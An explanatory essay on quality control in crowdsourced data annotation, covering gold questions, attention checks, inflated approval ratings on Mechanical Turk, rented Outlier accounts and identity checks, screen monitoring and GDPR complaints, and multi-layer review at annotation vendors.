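For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid almost £800 for human judgements of summaries and included a check designed to be simple and visible. Two language models passed it, but only 24% of the crowdworkers did, despite being offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging longer texts where the answer may be subjective. But when three-quarters of people fail a check, the check or the job may be partly at fault.

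Some requesters combine attention checks with a closer look at the work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and the team removed annotators who failed two or more. It also asked people to explain their choices in writing. Over the project, it removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks.

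### An ordinary set-up in 2025

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they used such checks together in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*. They studied AI image generators that confuse the meanings of a word, for example by drawing a car that is also an insect when asked for a "beetle". Workers on two Russian crowdsourcing platforms ticked every meaning they could see in each image.

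1. Applicants first did five training tasks. Of the 7,765 who started, 6,477 got at least three right.
2. They then sat an exam of 21 tasks with known answers. Only 1,138 people got the required 18 or more right.
3. During the real work, each new item had a 10% chance of being a hidden test. Workers who got one wrong lost access but still received their pay.
4. Anyone who answered in under a second was blocked for at least 14 days, and nobody could do more than 200 tasks a day.
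5. At least three people labelled each image, and up to nine if they disagreed.

The exam was demanding. A worker who answers 90% of questions correctly would have an 85% chance of passing, and one who answers 80% correctly would have a 37% chance. The hidden tests were stricter still. A worker who did 200 tasks in a day would see about 20 of them, and someone who gets 99% of such items right would have an 18% chance of missing at least one. In total, 455 workers were disqualified for failing hidden tests.

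This combination should stop people who guess, misunderstand the job or click without looking. The speed limit catches only the most blatant cases, because workers took 3.8 seconds per image on average. About 95% of the images did not show a double meaning, so someone who ticked the obvious meaning and never looked for a second could have passed most hidden tests, unless the researchers had included extra double-meaning images in them. The roughly 2,000 test images each came up about 29 times, which gave workers some chance to learn them. The tests also would not detect a worker who used a chatbot or lent the account to a friend, as long as the answers were right.

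The test images also had unambiguous answers, while many of the other images did not. For example, one image for the word "bark" showed a catlike animal emerging from the bark of a tree, and the animal might make someone think of a barking dog even though cats don't bark. Workers failed to reach the required agreement on 9,496 of the 104,450 images, and gold questions could not have been used to determine the right answers for those.

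### When the gold is wrong

Gold questions are cheap for simple labels. Labelling 10,000 car photographs three times each costs $1,800, and making one item in ten a gold question adds $200. If an expert paid $30 an hour spends three minutes on each of 100 gold questions, that adds another $150.

Mistakes in gold answers can do more harm, because they make honest workers fail. A requester who took gold questions from an existing dataset could expect about one in ten to be wrong, at the error rate Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet. With one wrong answer among the ten, a worker who is right 90% of the time fails about 5% of the time instead of 1.3%. With three wrong answers, the same worker fails about half the time. If workers lose access after a single miss, one wrong gold answer can remove nearly every careful worker who gets that question. For example, a worker who recognised ImageNet's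 mislabelled sidewinder would have failed a question based on its label.

One remedy is to let workers contest test questions, as Appen does. Appen also shows the requester what share of workers missed each question and what share contested it, so the requester can correct the question or switch it off. If too many people miss and contest the questions, Appen pauses the job automatically. A high miss rate may mean that the gold answer is wrong, but it may also mean that the question is hard or the instructions are unclear, so someone still has to check. The requester should also rescore workers who have already failed because of a bad question, or the correction will help only those who come later.

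Requesters can also retire old gold questions and add new ones. This limits how long leaked answers stay useful, but each new question takes an expert's time and may contain a mistake.

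## Why approval ratings stopped screening workers

Gold questions cost money, but Mechanical Turk also let requesters screen workers for free by approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters had accepted. Requesters could not look up an individual's rate, but they could set a minimum that workers had to meet to take the job. The default minimum was 95%, and many researchers used it.

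### How careless workers kept high ratings

An approval rate can expose bad workers only if requesters reject bad work, and they rarely did. Work that a requester ignored was approved automatically. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, give figures from CloudResearch, a company that helps academics run studies on Mechanical Turk. Of the thousands of researchers who used its service, 49% had never rejected a submission, and another 38% had rejected less than 1%. Researchers rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions overall.

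Researchers probably received far more poor work than they rejected, since studies of survey data typically find that 8–12% of responses are poor. Suppose 10% of submissions were poor and researchers rejected only poor ones. They would then have rejected one in 20 of the poor submissions. A worker whose submissions were all poor would have had an approval rate of about 95%, and a worker who submitted poor work half the time would have had about 97.5%.

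Researchers had several reasons to approve poor work. Many university ethics boards do not let them withhold payment. Judging quality takes time, there is no agreed standard for it, and a researcher may punish a worker who tried. Workers also rate requesters on sites such as Turkopticon. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which requesters with good reputations attracted work at twice the rate of those with bad ones, and the work was of the same quality. Rejecting a five-cent label therefore saved a requester little money and risked a complaint that could slow the next job. Most of the benefit of an accurate rating went to other requesters, which is why Hauser and colleagues call the system a collective action problem.

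### When 95% was enough

Screening workers by approval rate once worked. Hauser and colleagues link the belief that a high approval rate ensures good data to 2014 experiments by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti. In the first, 694 American workers filled in a personality survey, and most also got three attention checks. Of the workers with approval rates above 95%, 2.6% failed at least one check, compared with 33.9% of workers below 95%. About one in six of the low-rated workers said they had had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Adding attention checks did not improve the data from high-rated workers, so the researchers concluded that the approval rate was enough by itself.

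In their second experiment, the researchers recruited 537 high-rated workers in less than two days, but in ten days they found only about 30 workers with approval rates below 90%, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to $1. They suggested that Mechanical Turk might be driving bad workers out, or that requesters might be approving too much work and inflating everyone's rate. They considered the first explanation more likely.

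### Later tests of the threshold

*A panel for lemons?* (Matherly, 2019) found evidence for the second explanation. In five studies with 1,875 workers, requesters rated workers so generously that the ratings barely distinguished between them, except at the extreme of the scale and among workers with special status markers. Matherly advised researchers to require an approval rating of 99% instead of 95%. The tasks were largely subjective, which may have made differences in quality harder to see.

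The higher threshold left few people to hire. Hauser and colleagues tried recruiting American workers with a 99% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks, and found that fewer than 3,500 workers on the site qualified. They left that group out of their analysis, partly because it was too small to be useful to most researchers.

For their main comparison, Hauser and colleagues recruited about 300 people from CloudResearch's list of approved workers, about 300 from its list of blocked workers, and another 300 who only had to be in the United States and have a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks. CloudResearch had vetted about 165,000 workers, approving roughly 100,000 and blocking the other 65,000. It based these decisions on its own test surveys, technical signs such as suspicious locations, and records of which workers researchers had privately excluded from future studies.

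| Measure | Approved list | 95% approval rate | Blocked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay more than $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers after being asked not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

One person was willing to pay $780,000 for the soda. On most measures, the group with 95% approval rates fell between the approved and blocked workers, as expected if it contained both kinds. Five of the paper's six authors worked for CloudResearch, which runs the two lists, and some of the measures resemble the ones it uses for vetting, which gave approved workers an advantage. But the blocked workers also failed to show several well-known psychological effects that appeared in the other two groups.

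Hauser and colleagues also argue that quality had declined. In their study, 72% of the workers with 95% approval rates passed every attention check, and they put the figure for 2014 at 80–90%. This comparison is weaker than the one between the lists, because the share of high-rated workers who passed every check in the 2014 experiments ranged from 71% to 97%, depending on the workers' experience and whether the checks were familiar.

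### Agreeing with opposite statements

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, surveyed four groups of Americans in 2024, paying each person $1.15. The survey included 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as one about talking a lot and one about rarely talking. If people read the statements, those who agree more with one in a pair should agree less with the other, so the answers to each pair should be negatively correlated.

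| Sample | People | Pairs clearly negative | Pairs clearly positive | Correlation between "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect, CloudResearch's own survey panel | 100 | 21 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Mechanical Turk, no restrictions | 400 | 0 | 26 | 0.46 |
| Mechanical Turk, over 95% approval and 500 tasks | 600 | 0 | 26 | 0.27 |

In both Mechanical Turk samples, 96.3% of the pairs were positively correlated. The only exception was a pair about being a Democrat or a Republican. Kay suspects that workers took more care with those two statements because they thought the answers might qualify them for future studies.

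Careless people often click the same answer all the way down the page, or alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree", so they give similar answers to opposite statements. This can make the correlations positive, whereas random clicking would only push them towards zero. Suppose the careful people in a sample produce the correlation of −0.56 seen on Connect, and each of the others gives the same answer to both statements. If the two groups have the same average and spread, the correlation turns positive once the careless group makes up more than 36% of the sample.

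Kay also looked at each person's answers separately. In the unrestricted Mechanical Turk sample, 47.6% of people tended to give similar answers to opposite statements. Among workers with high approval rates and more than 500 tasks, the figure was 42.7%, so the restrictions Peer and colleagues had recommended ten years earlier made very little difference. The figure was 1% on Connect and zero on Prolific.

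Common attention checks did not fix the data either. Kay removed anyone who took less than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the survey's items in a row, or failed at least two of the four items that specified which answer to choose. These checks removed 47% of the unrestricted sample, but 18 of the 27 pairs were still clearly positive.

In the high-approval sample, the same checks removed 61% of the people, a larger share than in the unrestricted sample. Kay takes this to mean that many experienced workers were regularly careless and requesters approved their work anyway. Only seven of the 27 correlations remained clearly positive after the checks, partly because a smaller sample makes any correlation harder to establish. Still, 24 were above zero, and only the one about political parties was clearly negative.

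Kay's samples covered only a few days in 2024 and a small part of the workforce, but the result still gives requesters reason to consider the price per usable answer instead of the price per answer. Kay cites a 2023 comparison by Douglas and colleagues, who spent $4.36 for each high-quality respondent on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific, with the same base pay on both.

### The researcher's share of the blame

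A badly designed job can also produce bad data. Cuskley and Sulik made this argument in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (2024), the year before Kay's paper. They were answering Webb and Tangney, who reported in 2022 that only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk respondents were valid.

Cuskley and Sulik point out that 329 of the 529 never took part in the study, because they were ineligible or failed a quiz on the consent form. About 10% of those who took part failed the attention checks, below the 14–18% that earlier research found among motivated or supervised people in laboratories. Participants had to write 20 sentences in a survey that took up to 50 minutes and paid about $6. Cuskley and Sulik recommend surveys of five to 15 minutes and pay at least $12 an hour themselves. Bored and badly paid people may well write nonsense, and a requester could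 mistake them for bots.

These objections are weaker against Kay's study. It paid $1.15, which covers less than nine minutes at the stated rate of $8 an hour. The pay was lower than Cuskley and Sulik would offer, but people on Connect and Prolific gave sensible answers for the same amount.

The two papers largely agree on approval rates. Cuskley and Sulik say that a low rate may be a sign of poor work, but a high one does not guarantee good work. They compare hiring on Mechanical Turk without further checks to giving a job to the first person who answers a newspaper ad. They advise researchers to test a study on a small group, hire again only those who did well, or pay a company such as CloudResearch for vetted workers.

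### How ratings inflate

Ratings have become less useful on other sites too. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for holiday rentals.

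Ratings may have risen because freelancers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with what employers wrote. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The researchers also trained software on early reviews to predict the stars from the text. By the early standard, the comments in 2016 would have earned an average of 4.25 stars, but employers gave 4.86. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the increase came from lower standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at no less than 35–45%. The share depends on the method, but it is substantial in both versions.

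Employers were more honest in private. For a time, the site asked them whether they would hire the freelancer again and promised not to show anyone else the answer. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly anyone gave a good private answer and a bad public rating. Over nine months, private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

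Filippas and colleagues explain the rise as follows:

1. An employer receives poor work and considers giving a low rating.
2. A low rating would cost the freelancer future work. The employer feels part of that cost, through guilt, complaints or the loss of the freelancer's cooperation.
3. To avoid this, the employer gives a better rating than the work deserves, and the average rises.
4. When most freelancers have nearly five stars, future employers see four stars as a warning. A middling rating now does the harm that a bad one used to do.
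5. The next employer with a minor complaint is therefore reluctant to give even four stars, and the average rises again.

Their model simplifies this to two ratings, good and bad. After poor work, an employer gets a benefit b from telling the truth. A bad rating would cost the worker Δw in wages, and the employer bears a fraction c of that loss. The employer therefore gives a false good rating whenever b is at most c × Δw.

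Suppose good work is worth $100 to an employer and bad work nothing. Half the workers do good work 80% of the time, and the other half 20%. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating can expect $68 for the next job and one with a bad rating $32, so a bad rating costs the worker $36. Suppose also that telling the truth is worth $9 to every employer, and that c, the share of the worker's loss an employer feels, is spread evenly between zero and one. Employers who feel more than a quarter of the loss will then lie.

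As employers start giving good ratings to bad work, a good rating becomes less informative and worth less to workers. The market reaches equilibrium when 40% of employers report bad work honestly, at which point a bad rating costs the worker $22.50. Only 20% of ratings are then bad, even though half of all work is still bad.

This example explains false praise but not the whole spiral. With only two ratings, lying makes a bad rating hurt the worker less, because good ratings no longer mean much. Four stars can become a bad rating only on a scale with several levels, as the real one had. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions about how employers use the scale would change this part of the model.

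A change to the site made it possible to test how employers' scores change when a low score can hurt a worker. In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private scores, the site announced that it would show each freelancer's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. Employers therefore had little reason to fear an angry freelancer, but a low score could now make it harder for the freelancer to find work.

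Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of employers' written comments changed little. The gap between the scores employers gave and the scores predicted from their comments widened by an average of 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and it kept growing. The effect was small, but it suggests that anonymity does not stop inflation if raters care what happens to the person they rate. Filippas and colleagues mention another possible cause, that freelancers started telling employers how much the private scores mattered.

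Requesters on Mechanical Turk had even more reason to be lenient. They could only approve or reject work, and a rejection denied the worker pay and lowered the worker's approval rate.

### What a weak threshold tells a requester

Suppose half of a pool of 1,000 workers are bad, and requesters reject so little work that 95% of the good workers and 90% of the bad ones clear the approval-rating threshold. Then 475 good workers and 450 bad ones qualify, so 48.6% of the qualified workers are bad, compared with 50% of the whole pool. If only 10% of the bad workers cleared the threshold, 9.5% of the qualified workers would be bad.

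Failing the threshold is more informative than passing it. Of the 75 workers it excludes, 50 are bad, which fits Cuskley and Sulik's view that a low approval rate may be a warning sign. But excluding only 50 of the 500 bad workers does little to improve the data.

A stricter approval threshold does not necessarily help. Suppose a pool has 500 good workers and 500 bad ones, and a 99% minimum admits 60% of the good workers and 50% of the bad ones. Then 45.5% of those admitted would still be bad, and the requester would have 550 workers to choose from instead of the 925 admitted under the looser threshold.

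### Lists built from a requester's own tests

Requesters who stopped trusting approval rates could keep a private allowlist of workers they had tested themselves. Wessling, Huber and Netzer recommend that researchers build and manage a lasting panel of reliable Mechanical Turk workers. Leaving someone off such a list does not lower their approval rate or take away pay they have earned, so the requester has less reason to be lenient. Vendors can keep similar private records of the defects in each task author's work.

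*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a requester can build an allowlist partway through a project. The researchers paid eight Mechanical Turk workers to label each of several thousand Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. They measured agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority label for that post.

In small trials, raising the minimum approval rate from 96% to 98% and the minimum number of completed tasks from 100 to 1,000 increased agreement from 0.716 to 0.748, so the requirements still had some value. With other adjustments, agreement reached 0.798. But in the first two full batches of 1,000 posts, it fell to 0.746 and 0.710. A few prolific workers were labelling without reading, even though they met the 98% requirement.

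Rizoiu and colleagues then compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the other seven. They removed anyone who matched it less than 25% of the time and had that person's posts relabelled.

| Batch | Posts counted | Agreement before removal | Agreement after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Only posts where at least five of eight workers agreed | 0.746 | 0.866 |
| Second | Only posts where at least five of eight workers agreed | 0.710 | 0.908 |
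| First | All posts | 0.671 | 0.757 |
| Second | All posts | 0.597 | 0.716 |

The figures for all posts are the fairer test. In the second batch, after the bad workers were removed, the share of posts dropped for lack of agreement rose from 57% to 68%, which helped raise agreement on the remaining posts to 0.908. Removing people who disagree with the majority also raises agreement automatically, even if the majority is wrong.

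The researchers next limited later batches to an allowlist of workers who had labelled at least 20 posts and matched the majority at least half the time. Agreement across all posts in those batches was 0.740, compared with 0.671 and 0.597 in the first two batches. This is better evidence because it comes from new work, not from deleting the labels that disagreed.

Workers could pass the test for joining the list without reading the posts, though. In the finished dataset, 78% of the posts were labelled "neither", so someone who clicked "neither" every time would have matched the majority on roughly that share of posts and easily qualified. Gold questions with equal numbers of each answer would have exposed that person.

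Like any entry test, an allowlist does not stop people from slacking off later, so the requester has to keep testing.

### The cost to newcomers

All of these filters make it harder for a new worker to start. Rizoiu and colleagues required workers to have completed 1,000 tasks. They paid ten cents for a set of five posts, which took about 45 seconds. At that speed and price, a newcomer would need 12.5 hours to complete 1,000 tasks, would earn $100, and would have to do them for requesters with lower requirements.

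Rejections also hurt newcomers more. Someone with 20 submissions drops to 95% after a single rejection and would have been excluded from Kay's high-approval sample, even if they had met its minimum number of tasks. Someone with 5,000 submissions could have 249 rejected and still qualify. The approval cutoff can therefore exclude careful beginners while admitting careless veterans. Requesters who know how much a rejection harms a beginner have another reason not to reject work, which makes the ratings even less reliable.

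Strict filters can also slow the work and screen out people a researcher wants. When Rizoiu and colleagues tightened their requirements, a batch of 200 posts took about four days instead of less than one. Cuskley and Sulik note that the most active workers usually have high approval rates, so researchers who want people with less survey experience may do better with a lower minimum approval rate.

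A test open to everyone would let newcomers show what they can do, but they need a reason to take it. Rizoiu and colleagues tried an unpaid test of ten posts. In the first attempt, which also required a 97% approval rate and 500 completed tasks, nobody completed any of the work. After the researchers relaxed those requirements, 47 people took the test and 11 scored at least 80%, but workers completed only 20 of the 1,600 assignments.

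A paid test would not have to cost much. A trial of 50 gold questions at six cents each costs $3 per applicant, or about $6 for each good worker found if half the applicants are bad. The earlier job of labelling each of 10,000 car photographs three times needed at least 38 workers. Finding them this way would add about $230 to a bill of $1,800, plus the cost of writing the questions. The requester would also need to keep the trial open to replace workers who leave.

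## Who is really doing the work: false locations, rented accounts and identity checks

A paid trial result, like an approval rating, is tied to an account, and someone else may be using that account by the time the real work starts. Identity fraud includes these cases and those where the approved worker is not in the country the buyer thinks.

Work done through a rented account may still be good. If someone in Nairobi uses a rented Spanish account to label the colours of cars correctly, the requester loses little. The worker will also pass hidden gold questions, because these test the accuracy of whoever is doing the work. But a requester who wants Spaniards' opinions of a chatbot's Spanish gets the wrong data, however carefully the worker answers.

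### The "bots" on Mechanical Turk

In the summer of 2018, researchers running surveys on Mechanical Turk noticed a surge of poor answers, such as "good study" in reply to an open-ended question. Many came from the same map coordinates. Rumours spread that bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically, had overrun the site.

In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman linked the suspicious coordinates to about 60 locations with server farms, buildings full of computers that people can connect through from anywhere. A worker abroad who connects through an American server farm appears to be in the United States. Both worked for CloudResearch, which had just introduced tools for blocking these connections. They invited 560 workers who had submitted more than 80% of their work through server farms, and over 140 took a 20-minute survey for $2. For comparison, they surveyed 100 other workers with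 approval rates above 95% and used the tools to block server farms.

They found no bots. Everyone in both groups passed a captcha, and nobody filled in a hidden answer box that a program would have completed but a person could not see. The server-farm workers also took nearly twice as long as the ordinary workers, which would be odd for a program written to earn money quickly. The two groups differed in their English. Of the ordinary workers, 96% passed a four-question vocabulary test, while most of the server-farm workers failed it. Shown a picture of an eggplant, 95% of the ordinary workers used that American name, while 89% of the server-farm workers used the Indian name, brinjal.

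Their data was mostly poor. More than half of them answered a personality questionnaire about as inconsistently as someone choosing at random. But they did well on short questions in simple English. They answered correctly when asked whether Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet or lower than 45,000, and their own estimates of its height were closer to the truth than the ordinary workers' were. A requester who needed car photographs labelled might have got good labels from these same workers.

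CloudResearch had a commercial interest in the result. The study also cannot show how much the blocking tools alone improved the data, because the comparison group was selected by approval rate as well as location. Ahler, Roush and Sood ran three surveys on Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2020. They also found no evidence of a bot epidemic, but they judged 25–35% of the data to be dubious in quality.

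### The market in rented accounts

People have more reason to fake a location when the work pays by the hour. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, hires people around the world to write prompts and rate chatbot answers, and bases their pay on local wages. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade Outlier accounts. They also saw accounts with similar companies, including Prolific, for sale.

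A seller creates an account as follows:

1. The seller finds someone who lives in a well-paid country and will lend their name, address and phone number.
2. The seller starts the sign-up through a residential proxy, a service that makes the connection appear to come from an ordinary home in that country.
3. Outlier sends a text message to the resident's phone and asks for photo ID, which the resident supplies.
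4. Once Outlier has verified the account, the seller uses it or sells it. Alternatively, the resident keeps it and hires a "tasker" abroad to do the work for a share of the pay.

One of the reporters, using the name Bartolome and a Spanish phone number, went through this process with a seller called Felix and stopped when Outlier asked for the photo ID.

The pay gap explains the account prices. One seller asked $70 for a European account that he said paid $35 an hour, so a buyer could recover the price in two hours. When the reporters offered taskers 40% of an account's earnings, one replied that a Canadian account holder gave him 50%. At $35 an hour, a 40% share would give the tasker $14 and leave $21 for the account holder, who does none of the tasks. An Indian account cost $25, and few people wanted one because the pay was low.

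Some people also rent accounts because they cannot get work under their own names. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, employed many people in Kenya until it closed its business there in March 2024. All six people who offered to work for the reporters as taskers were from Kenya and said they could get around Outlier's location blocks. If Outlier paid the same rate everywhere, workers would have less reason to rent a European account, but its wage bill would rise. People in countries where Outlier does not hire would also still need someone else's account.

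Nobody outside these groups knows how big the market is. Felix claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Some may have no accounts to sell: the reporters paid $100 to the man offering the $35-an-hour account, who then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

### What a rented account hides

A developer may pay extra for physicists, and the vendor may have checked the account holder's degree, but someone else may be doing the work. A man called Mugo offered the reporters a team in Kenya for maths, physics and chemistry accounts. His team may have known physics, but the developer could not learn that from the account holders' qualifications.

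An account can also misrepresent a worker's language. Jonathan, a tasker from Nairobi, said he had been working on an Italian account and that his expertise was in mathematics. He may have solved equations correctly, but a developer would be wrong to treat his opinion of an Italian sentence as a native speaker's.

Renting an account also breaks confidentiality, even if the work is excellent. To prove his experience, Jonathan sent a stranger pictures that showed project names. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether taskers could give malicious people access to sensitive material, but Outlier did not answer directly.

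The market can also undermine redundancy. Mugo said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Suppose a team that shares its answers controls 40 of the 100 accounts on a small project, and three randomly chosen accounts label each item. The team will cast the majority of votes on 35% of the items, compared with only about 0.5% if the project has 1,000 accounts. Small specialist projects are therefore more exposed than large general ones.

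### Address and device checks

The cheapest identity check uses software to compare a worker's internet address with lists of known server farms and virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide a user's location. This works against ordinary VPNs because their addresses are well known. It is much weaker against residential proxies, which all six Kenyan taskers said they could use.

A vendor can also check devices, and one computer logging in to 40 accounts is good reason to investigate. Sellers seem to know this, because the man who took the reporters' $100 charged $30 of it for a "fraud extension", presumably a browser add-on meant to disguise the user.

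Outlier evidently catches some rented accounts. Mugo complained that it kept marking his accounts as fraudulent. He was sure his proxies were not the reason, but could not work out what was. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier said the company had begun banning significantly more people. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it used "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", but its statement included no figures on how many rented accounts it caught or how many honest workers it suspended by mistake.

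Location checks can easily flag honest workers. Moss and Litman point out that services that look up the location of IP addresses sometimes give dozens of them the same coordinates, so two honest workers in one city can look like one person with two accounts. The bans on members of the same household that Kauffman describes are a similar mistake. A worker who is travelling or uses a VPN for privacy may also look like a fraudster.

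### Documents, faces and interviews

A document check can establish that an ID is genuine, and a selfie or video can help the vendor check that the ID's owner took part. Together, these checks should stop people who invent an identity or use a stolen document. They do little against account renting, because the document is real and its owner is cooperating. If Bartolome had gone ahead, Outlier would have received a genuine ID from a resident of Spain.

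Some vendors therefore repeat the check. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), Scale's privacy policy allows the company and its contractors, including the identity-verification company Persona, to collect selfies, ID images and audio or video recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards. Repeat checks should work better against sold accounts than rented ones, because a buyer will struggle to pass a later face check without the original owner's help, which a renter can ask for. An unexpected check with a short deadline would make renting more awkward too.

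Each time a vendor repeats an identity check, it also risks rejecting honest workers. Suppose a face check wrongly rejects 1% of them each time, perhaps because of a poor camera or an old passport photo. If the vendor runs it monthly and the errors are independent, about 11% of honest workers will fail at least once in a year. If the same workers fail every month because of an old photo, fewer people will be affected. A quick review by a person would limit the harm, but a vendor that suspends people automatically will lose good workers. Document checks also exclude qualified people who have no valid ID.

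An interview tests knowledge as well as identity. Mercor's AI interviewer questioned the copywriter Katya by webcam before she could start. A good interview shows that the person on camera could talk sensibly about the subject that day, possibly with help. But it does not show who does the work the following week, unless the vendor compares the recording with later face checks. For writing jobs, an interview may also put off good writers who are nervous speakers.

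### Screen monitoring

Screen monitoring continues after the worker starts. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Outlier published on 19 August 2026. On monitored projects, Outlier's software takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it may keep video for 90 days. The screenshots can include other browser tabs, notifications and private messages.

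This could expose someone who has a chatbot open in another window or is controlling the computer remotely. But according to Scale, the software cannot record from the webcam or microphone. It therefore shows what is on the screen but not who is using the computer. Someone else who logs in directly and works normally would produce the same pictures as the account holder. A worker can also consult a chatbot on a phone without leaving any trace on the monitored screen.

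False alarms are a serious risk because there are so many pictures. A 40-hour work week generates about 2,400 of them. If the software wrongly flagged one picture in 10,000, an honest full-time worker would face a false alarm about once a month. According to the notice, automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single picture.

### The complaints against Scale AI

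These checks collect a great deal of personal data from people who are not suspected of anything. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead and each worker complained in their own country.

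The complaints concern web trackers, Persona's repeated face checks, and workers' unanswered requests for their own data. In the French case, noyb alleges that a tracking service called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) reports that researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that studies platform work, found they could turn such a log into a video of the whole work session. In the Dutch case, a record of one worker's network traffic from May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn and Google, among others.

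Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". According to EconoTimes, the company said it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent. Scale also said its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and make payments accurate, and that workers turn on the screen-recording tool themselves.

Fraud prevention justifies collecting some of this data much better than the rest. A face check directly addresses account renting, even if a determined renter can get round it. A log of someone's typing might conceivably reveal that a different person has taken over the account. But telling LinkedIn or Facebook which page a worker has open doesn't help establish who the worker is. Popular AI notes that Outlier's privacy policy describes sharing personal information with social-media and advertising networks for marketing.

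The data can also harm workers if it leaks, and they can't replace facial data the way they can change a password. Mercor faces lawsuits over the alleged exposure of contractors' recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor says it strongly disputes the claims.

Scale's argument about consent also has a weakness. In the August notice, the company says that its legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR is "legitimate interests", not consent. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers who refuse monitoring can stay on Outlier but cannot do paid work on any project that requires it.

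noyb wants regulators to investigate and consider fines. No regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision.

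## Layers of review inside large annotation vendors

A vendor that knows who is working still has to check whether the work is good. Majority votes and gold questions help with short labels, but a vendor that sells long written answers usually has to pay people to read them. Large vendors do this in layers, so several people may check the same answer before the client gets it.

### From entry test to client acceptance

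Suppose an AI developer orders 10,000 written answers to medical questions, and one worker gives a dose of a blood pressure drug that is ten times too high. Vendors differ in the details, but a full process has six stages:

1. Entry test: applicants take a test or an interview before they join the project. The worker in this example passed.
2. Worker: the worker writes the answer, following the project's instructions.
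3. Reviewer: another worker compares the answer with the instructions, then approves it, corrects it or sends it back.
4. Senior reviewer: a more experienced worker checks what the reviewer approved, and may settle appeals from workers who think a reviewer was wrong.
5. Sample audit: the vendor's staff draw a random sample from the finished batch and read it closely. Too many faults in the sample send the whole batch back.
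6. Client acceptance: the developer runs its own checks, then accepts the batch or asks for repairs.

People can move between these roles quickly. A few days after Katya's copywriting project at Mercor ended, the company offered her a job judging other people's conversations with a chatbot. According to 凤凰网, the offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call took place 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Many of the chatbot's users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

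### What three reviews leave behind

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 medical answers contain a fault. Three people read every answer in turn, and each would catch 70% of the faults working alone. If their misses are independent, the first reader leaves 300 faults, the second leaves 90 and the third leaves 27, or 2.7% of the original faults. If all three miss the same faults, the second and third readers catch nothing new and 300 faults remain, or 30%.

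Real projects probably fall in between. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 faults are wrong doses, and no reader knows enough medicine to notice them. Each reader catches 700 of the other 800 faults, so each still catches 70% overall. But three readings now leave about 202 faults, nearly all of them wrong doses.

| How the readers' misses relate | Faults left after one reading | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
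| Independent | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| Nobody notices wrong doses, other misses independent | 300 | 213 | 202 |
| Everyone misses the same faults | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Each extra reading costs as much as the one before but catches fewer faults. At $10 per answer, reading all 10,000 answers costs $100,000. If reviewers miss faults independently of one another, the first reading costs $143 for each fault it catches, the second $476 and the third $1,587. If no reviewer notices wrong doses, the third reading costs about $9,100 per fault, and the vendor would do better to spend that money on a pharmacist.

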